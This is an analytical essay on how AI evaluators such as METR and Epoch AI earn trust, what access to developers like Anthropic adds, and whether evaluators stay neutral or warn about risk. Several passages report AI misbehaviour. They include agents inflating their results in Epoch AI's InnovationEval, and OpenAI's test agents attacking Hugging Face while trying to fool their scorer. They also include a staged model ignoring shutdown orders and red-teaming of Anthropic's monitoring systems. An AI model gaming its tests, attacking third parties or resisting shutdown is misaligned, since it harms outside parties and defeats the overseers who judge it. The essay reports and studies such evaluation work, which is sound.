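An evaluator has standing when the public, officials and developers are willing to rely on what it publishes. Press coverage doesn't prove that they are. The idea that good conduct leads to trust is mostly an inference, because the available evidence seldom shows why someone believed a finding. In a few cases, though, the evidence does show who relied on the work.

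### How public research can earn trust

METR keeps the data behind both versions of its time-horizon suite in a public repository, and METR (2025) also released the data and code from its first productivity trial. Nguyen and Fithian, ErnestScribbler, and Moss, all outside METR, reanalyzed the time-horizon data and found something to correct. Because they worked from METR's numbers, readers could see how much each objection mattered. Nathan Witkin's complaint about the messiest tasks also relied on results in METR's own paper.

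Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This is the clearest sign that a developer relies on public research, though it shows confidence in Epoch AI's method and not necessarily in every score Epoch AI publishes.

Results that go against an evaluator's expectations are harder to dismiss as advocacy. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed programmers down, a result in tension with its own graph of rapidly growing time horizons. A year later, METR was surprised to find substantial acceleration in its work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected this, and that he was surprised they hadn't. Epoch AI has published unfavorable results about companies that paid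 it for other work. In its InnovationEval test, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic fell far short of a recent human technique and inflated their results.

Surprising findings do attract attention. Of the 23 dated press items on METR's home page, ten are from July 10 to July 21, 2025, the 12 days starting with the trial's publication. But some people probably shared the slowdown result because they already thought AI coding was hype, and they may not have trusted METR's next finding if it pointed the other way.

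It is unclear whether publishing corrections helps an organization's standing. METR and Epoch AI both publish their revisions, and METR told readers of its winter progress report that its trial method was "now unreliable". Careful readers may trust its remaining numbers more as a result, while others may remember only that METR got something wrong.

Outsiders can check a dated forecast against later results. METR's seven-month trend proved too slow for every leading model in the following year, as anyone could see from its chart. The *AI 2027* forecasters kept using METR's data despite the failed projection, and they shortened their assumed doubling time when METR re-measured its models. But they are specialists who know the confidence intervals, so their behavior doesn't show what a senator or a newspaper reader would do.

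### What METR still needs from developers

An evaluator can publish without permission, but it has to be able to run the models it measures. To use its private tasks, METR also needs a service that supports zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't store the prompts or the answers, since stored tasks could end up in training data. For models that are free to download, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data. A developer could therefore prevent METR from using its private tasks by changing its retention terms, without refusing a test.

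Developers also retire models, which is partly why METR re-measured fewer than half of its models on the larger suite. Outsiders can rerun a downloadable model if they kept a copy, but they can't run a closed model after its developer withdraws it. Closed models set most of the records on METR's graph, so outsiders will become unable to repeat many of its early measurements.

METR has to take some developer claims about training data on trust. Its own checks can't determine whether Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the suite's public tasks, so METR relies on Anthropic's assurance that it did not.

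Long tasks also cost more to run. The developers METR has worked with (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) have given it free use of their models, which METR uses for both research and evaluations. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $6,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Six runs, METR's usual number, would cost $36,000, and a suite of 30 such tasks would cost more than $1 million per model, excluding the model's own tokens. METR could pay for some of this from the $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026, so free use saves it a lot of money but probably isn't necessary for the work.

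These constraints help explain the gaps in METR's published series. METR can add a model to its graph at once when it tests in partnership with the developer, as it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It added Gemini 3 Pro on February 3, 2026, 11 weeks after the model's release. METR was rebuilding its suite during that time, which may explain part of the delay. GPT-5.5 was still missing in May 2026, although Epoch AI's index ranked a version of it among the strongest models of that spring.

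METR says models are missing from its graph because its capacity is limited, not because any developer refused. It prioritizes models whose results bear on the risks of autonomous AI, so the missing models are not a random sample. The highest point on the graph may well not represent the best model in the world.

### The redacted assessment and the public update

In November 2026 METR published two studies that show what access to a developer adds and how much staff time it takes. For the first, an assessment of Anthropic published on November 5, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, or roughly half a person-year. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, Bot Mutiny reports. They also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform and internal data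 on pretraining and reinforcement learning. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that covered only public models.

| | Assessment of Anthropic, November 5 | Capability update, November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is Anthropic improving its models faster, and is AI the reason? | What can public models do, and how fast is that changing? |
| Evidence | Internal data, unreleased models, interviews | METR's own tests of public models |
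| Developer's control over the text | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | None |
| What readers can examine | Index estimates and alternative analyses, but not most of the key evidence | Methods, robustness checks and technical appendices |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Readers can follow the part of the analysis that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

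Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the industry-wide figure would be misleading instead.

The public record alone would have supported a weaker conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. METR's public time horizons also show no obvious doubling in the pace of progress. On the January suite, horizons for models since 2024 doubled every 89 days, while the November estimate was about 110 days. The two estimates use different tasks and cover different periods,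 so they can't rule out a speedup at one company, but they do show that nobody could have derived METR's conclusion about Anthropic from METR's chart.

The cause of the speedup is even harder to check from outside. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Starting from the industry-wide figure of 1.4 and crediting AI with half of the increase gives only 1.2. Choosing between these values requires evidence about how Anthropic's research works, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

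Anthropic said it redacted material that might have helped its rivals move faster. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. The agreed terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden information, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

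METR's own employees had to work around the redactions too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report. That week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed it, but stressed that this was her own opinion.

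Access let METR catch a difference between Anthropic's public and private claims that no study of public models could have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

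That check is useful because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

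### Did public reputation help METR get in?

The order of events is consistent with METR's research having helped it gain access to Anthropic. METR published its time-horizon paper in March 2025 and its productivity trial that July. In October it reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems, according to METR's list of updates. On October 15, 2026, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees workspace, company hardware and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team.

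METR's public research also gave it better arguments. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such questions. Any reviewer could have raised that doubt, but METR had evidence that developers had misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points. Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months after this criticism. A company that wants outsiders to believe a favorable review has reason to choose a reviewer that also publishes criticism.

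A finding also spreads more easily when it comes from a well-known organization. AP (2026) attributed the assessment to "an independent monitoring group", a description that would carry less weight if nobody had heard of the group. The description is debatable, since Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, raised questions about the independence and transparency of evaluators who work inside the company they assess. Outsiders also can't repeat an interview with Anthropic's staff, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

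METR had access to AI models long before it had a reputation. METR's *研究*, the Chinese version of its research list, dates its account of early tests of GPT-4 and Claude to March 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Its first public report came out that July. Personal contacts, technical skill and a willingness to keep secrets could explain those early tests, and they may still matter more than reputation. In February 2026 METR published an account of how it protects confidential information, and in August it disclosed two security incidents in which it believes attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer deciding whether to share unreleased results would surely care about both.

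Anthropic also had reasons to give METR access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down. An outside finding of rapid acceleration supported his argument. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it reasons both to seek a credible assessment and to protect its secrets.

The evidence that reputation improved METR's bargaining position is mixed. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic can demand redactions to METR's risk analysis but cannot veto its publication. In June, however, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was equally well known in both cases, so the difference probably reflects what each company was willing to accept.

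How much developers share also seems to depend on the subject of the research. In METR's pilot with four developers that spring, the companies shared internal models and their raw reasoning. METR reported that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report noted. Anthropic took part in that pilot but then removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment, which dealt with how it makes its models better. METR's standing had hardly fallen in those months, but the information was worth more to a competitor.

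Comparing the terms Anthropic offers lesser-known evaluators would be a better test, but such agreements are rarely public. Reputation may get an evaluator invited, and may make a company reluctant to be seen suppressing the evaluator's conclusions, without giving the evaluator any power over what the company hides. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not depend on the goodwill of Anthropic or METR.

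## Neutral measurement or warning about risk

Readers who trust an evaluator's data may still wonder whether the evaluator wants a particular answer. Epoch AI says it takes no side in debates about AI. METR says it worries about a catastrophe, but it publishes results that weaken the case for alarm as well as results that strengthen it. Palisade Research, another nonprofit, builds demonstrations meant to warn people about what AI systems can do. These differences matter most in the debate over whether to slow AI development.

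### What the organizations say

Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes its work as "neutral to any specific agenda". Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, explained in June 2025 that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organization is "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to help the public understand AI.

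Sevilla also rules out official policy recommendations. Epoch AI may still describe a policy's effects, for instance that a law based on training compute will cover more and more developers unless its threshold rises. It leaves others to decide how many developers the law should cover. Sevilla encourages staff members to publish their own opinions.

METR's mission is to publish evidence about AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. It also says its highest priority is for its company assessments to be accurate and impartial.

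METR also gives governments more direct advice than Epoch AI does. It has suggested changes to draft federal guidance on AI risk and promoted the idea that companies should plan stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents and how to anticipate more of them. But none of the posts METR listed up to early November 2026 has a title or summary that calls for slower AI development.

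Demonstrations like Palisade's can show that a behavior is possible, but even an honest one may not show how common it is. If a model ignores an order to shut down in three of 100 staged runs, those three runs are enough to show that the behavior can happen, and a video of one would be memorable. Anyone measuring the danger would also have to report the other 97 runs and ask how closely the staged setting resembles real use.

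### What staff say for themselves

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has called for slower AI development as a personal view. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes her May 2026 statement that AI capable of causing human extinction was quite possibly only a few years away, and that experts did not have the situation in hand. She wrote that a reasonable civilization "would clearly be taking things much more slowly". In 2025 she made a similar argument on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, saying she would expect most people to agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth "a whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilization.

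The case for slowing down AI depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a delay would remove. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so if a one-year delay removed that whole risk, it would save more expected lives than it lost, even if advanced AI could have prevented every death that year. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save eight million expected lives, and would be worthwhile only if AI would have prevented fewer deaths than that during the year. Time horizons and compute trends don't measure the size of the risk or the effect of a delay, so anyone who uses METR's chart to argue for slowing down needs those numbers from elsewhere.

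Ajeya Cotra's work shows how a researcher can keep findings separate from opinions. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let Cotra, another METR researcher and one from Redwood Research investigate for six days. Their 91-page report corrected the accepted explanation, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their test, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the program that would score them. The researchers also disclosed that the model they used to analyze the agents' transcripts might have misled them.

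Cotra wrote in her own newsletter that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Anyone with the same transcripts could check the report's account of what the agents did, but not the 50% figure, because there is no agreed list of steps to a takeover.

Readers can easily confuse an organization's findings with its staff's personal views. Haggstrom, who wants legislation and binding international agreements, argues that Barnes's words carry more weight because of her position at METR. Platformer's columnist drew on both the report and Cotra's newsletter to ask whether the government should heed calls for a slowdown. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra would speak to senators of both parties on September 16, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI. The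 senators probably knew where she worked, even if she spoke only for herself.

Barnes's statement also goes further than what many AI company employees have asked for. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They want the world to be able to slow down, but leave open whether it should do so now.

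### Why an evaluator might stay neutral

Abigail Olvera, a policy researcher, told Epoch AI that it was "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington, because people didn't suspect it of motivated reasoning. Epoch AI chose that quotation for its own impact report, so the range of groups that use its work is better evidence. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index in its forecasting model. Google DeepMind, the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates, and the EU AI Office all paid for Epoch AI's work in 2025. These groups want different things from AI, and some would probably have avoided an organization that campaigned for a slowdown.

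A neutral evaluator also has less to lose from an unexpected result. A group that raised money to campaign against fast AI progress would have to explain to its donors why it had published evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. METR faces some of this pressure too. It refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies, but its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks, and they may be more willing to fund alarming results.

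METR argues for restraint on the grounds that its researchers could be wrong. In 2025 it described two extremes in how to communicate a surprising result. It could publish only the conclusions it believes, which misleads people if its view of the world is mistaken, or it could publish bare data, which hurried readers will predictably misread. METR tries to find a balance, and aims to convince "an intelligent, informed and sceptical audience" even if that means having less influence. It thinks there can be a place for "advocacy-shaped" communication, but it doesn't want to design tests mainly to provoke strong emotions.

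Neutrality would matter even more if companies agreed to slow down together. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators such as METR a permanent place inside it, partly to verify any commitments about pace. If an evaluator had campaigned for the agreement, any company it caught breaking the terms could easily dismiss the finding as biased.

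Gyges (2026) thinks METR could not do this job, for different reasons. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also says METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR would still have these problems if it took no side on policy.

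### Why neutrality can mislead

Choosing what to measure involves judgment, and METR's choice partly reflected its concern about danger. On AXRP, David Rein of METR gave three reasons why its tasks come mostly from software: programming and AI research are closest to the dangers METR worries about, developers concentrate on them, and a program can grade the results. Rein called the objection that this choice overstates what AI can do elsewhere "basically a legitimate concern."

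An evaluator worried mainly about office jobs might have started with visual computer use, where METR later found far shorter time horizons. The time horizon reported in March 2025 would then have been roughly a minute instead of 50 minutes. The growth rate might have been similar, but the result would have received less press attention.

Other choices matter much less. In Thomas Kwa's note on the limits of time horizons, METR estimates that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, for example because top engineers at AI companies would finish the tasks faster than the people METR hired. A factor of 1.25 is only a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months. Kwa called these choices reasonable but said they were "certainly judgement calls".

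Epoch AI also chooses which questions to study. Sevilla writes that it has "an opinionated view on what questions are most important". Someone who learns about AI mainly from its charts will know far more about the growth of computing power than about, say, how AI affects the people whose work it replaces. Even if every chart is accurate, that reader could come away with the wrong priorities.

An evaluator's silence can also mislead people. In an earlier forum comment, posted as a personal view, Barnes listed what most discourages people from criticizing AI companies over safety, including confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and a wish to be "neutral experts rather than an advocacy group". She also explained that METR had written one post to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and "would tell us if anything really concerning was happening".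 Anyone who believes that will take METR's silence as reassurance. Her 2026 statement addressed the same mistaken assumption, that some expert must be handling the problem.

People who see a serious danger arguably have a duty to say so. A doctor who reports a test result accurately but doesn't say that it is grave hasn't helped the patient much. Doctors, however, know how thousands of earlier cases turned out, while there are no past AI takeovers to check a warning against. Without such a record, it makes more sense to label these warnings as opinion, as Barnes and Cotra did, than to withhold them.

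### Results that suited opposite sides

In METR's 2025 productivity trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down, a result that suited skeptics of AI. METR led with the slowdown, although many of its researchers worry that humanity is unprepared for highly capable AI. A group devoted to warning people would have been tempted to lead with how badly the programmers misjudged their own speed.

In the short term, that choice probably left some people with a less accurate picture of AI than a more selective headline would have. But the choice also made it harder to accuse METR of publishing only results that support its fears.

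The time-horizon plot was useful to people who warn about AI. Haggstrom has shown it in more than 20 talks and called it the most important diagram published in 2025. But one early objection, the forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, came from someone who shared their fear. It argues that acting as if human-level AI were nearly certain by 2030 gives up opportunities, such as building careers and gaining influence in slow-moving institutions, that would matter if such AI came in 2040 or later. The post also warns that people would "look pretty crazy for setting off a false alarm".

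Time horizons grew faster than METR's published trend, so that warning was not wrong about the pace of progress on METR's tasks. But the chart covers too few kinds of work to show whether AI will soon match people at most kinds of work.

In November 2026, METR published two findings that suited opposite sides of the debate over pausing AI development. On November 5, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls to slow down, and Newsroom America reported that the finding sparked fears of AI improving itself without human help. On November 20, METR reported that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. A campaigner for a pause would quote the first finding and an opponent would quote the second,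 so an organization working for either side would have had a reason to withhold one of them.

### The Mechanize dispute

In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and associate director of Epoch AI, left with three colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for training AI to automate work. Many people who worry about AI risk think speeding up automation is dangerous, and Epoch AI had close ties to them from the start. When Epoch announced its launch, it described working closely with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving.

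Sevilla defends Epoch AI's work by arguing that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. When Epoch AI posted his essay on LessWrong, one reader replied that three Epoch AI staff had just made "an incredibly bad decision", apparently meaning Mechanize. The commenter wondered how much their choice should count against Sevilla's claim, since they knew far more about AI than the average reader. Another commenter recalled that people had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment.

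The objection rests on only a few people, and it assumes that Mechanize's founders misunderstood the data. They may have read it correctly and wanted a different future than the commenter did. Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch AI co-founder, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. People with access to the same data went in nearly opposite directions, so the data can't have led everyone to speed up AI.

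But this is also a problem for Sevilla. Better information helps people get what they want, which is good for the public only if what they want is. Suppose the world puts 100 units of effort into making AI more powerful and ten into making it safe, and good data makes both 10% more effective. The ratio stays at ten to one, but the gap grows from 90 units to 99. Whether the data does harm depends on whether safety work has to keep up in proportion or in absolute terms, and nobody knows which.

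Sevilla's better argument is that, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. OpenAI already knows how many chips it uses, so a public estimate is more useful to a senator than to OpenAI. This argument works well for data on compute and data centers, but less well for benchmarks and research on scaling, which developers can use directly. Sevilla concedes that many of Epoch AI's projects may help advance AI, and OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

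Sevilla wrote of the departures that founding companies isn't Epoch AI's purpose, but that staff naturally leave when they want to do something else. If they want to make money from work they did there, Epoch AI may negotiate a fair price with them. This is consistent with neutrality, but it is also what critics dislike about neutrality, since an organization that takes no position on whether advancing AI is good has little basis for objecting when its staff leave to advance it.

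### Whether measurement feeds hype

Epoch AI's founders thought the AI industry needed "more rigor and empiricism in place of the hype and vibes". Critics reply that charts of steep growth can also produce hype. Skeptics say such charts make AI look more capable than it is, which helps companies sell it and raise money. People worried about risk say the charts encourage companies to race. Both groups had some grounds to complain about METR's chart, which investors followed closely and many readers misread.

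METR replies that if it published no short summary of its results, others with less context would write their own, probably with less care. This justifies publishing a headline, but not a vague one. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Barnes gave a more basic reason for measuring at all, which is that the world should understand what is happening with AI but doesn't. Without outside measurements, the public would have to rely on figures from the companies, which have more to gain from hype.

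Both organizations have also published many discouraging results. This is good evidence that they aren't trying to promote AI, but their work could still promote it, since an investor can ignore those results and cite only the growth curve.

Platformer reported that investors dismissed talk of an AI slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to capture their regulators. An evaluator that called for a slowdown would invite suspicion of helping those companies, particularly if it uses their models for free.

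Published results can't fully show whether an evaluator is slanted, because a slanted one could leave out studies with unfavorable results. Medical researchers face the same problem, and they register many trials publicly before starting so that outsiders can notice when a result never appears. METR does something similar for time horizons by saying in advance when it will publish an estimate. If evaluators also registered their trials and surveys, both skeptics and campaigners could check whether unwelcome findings went unpublished.
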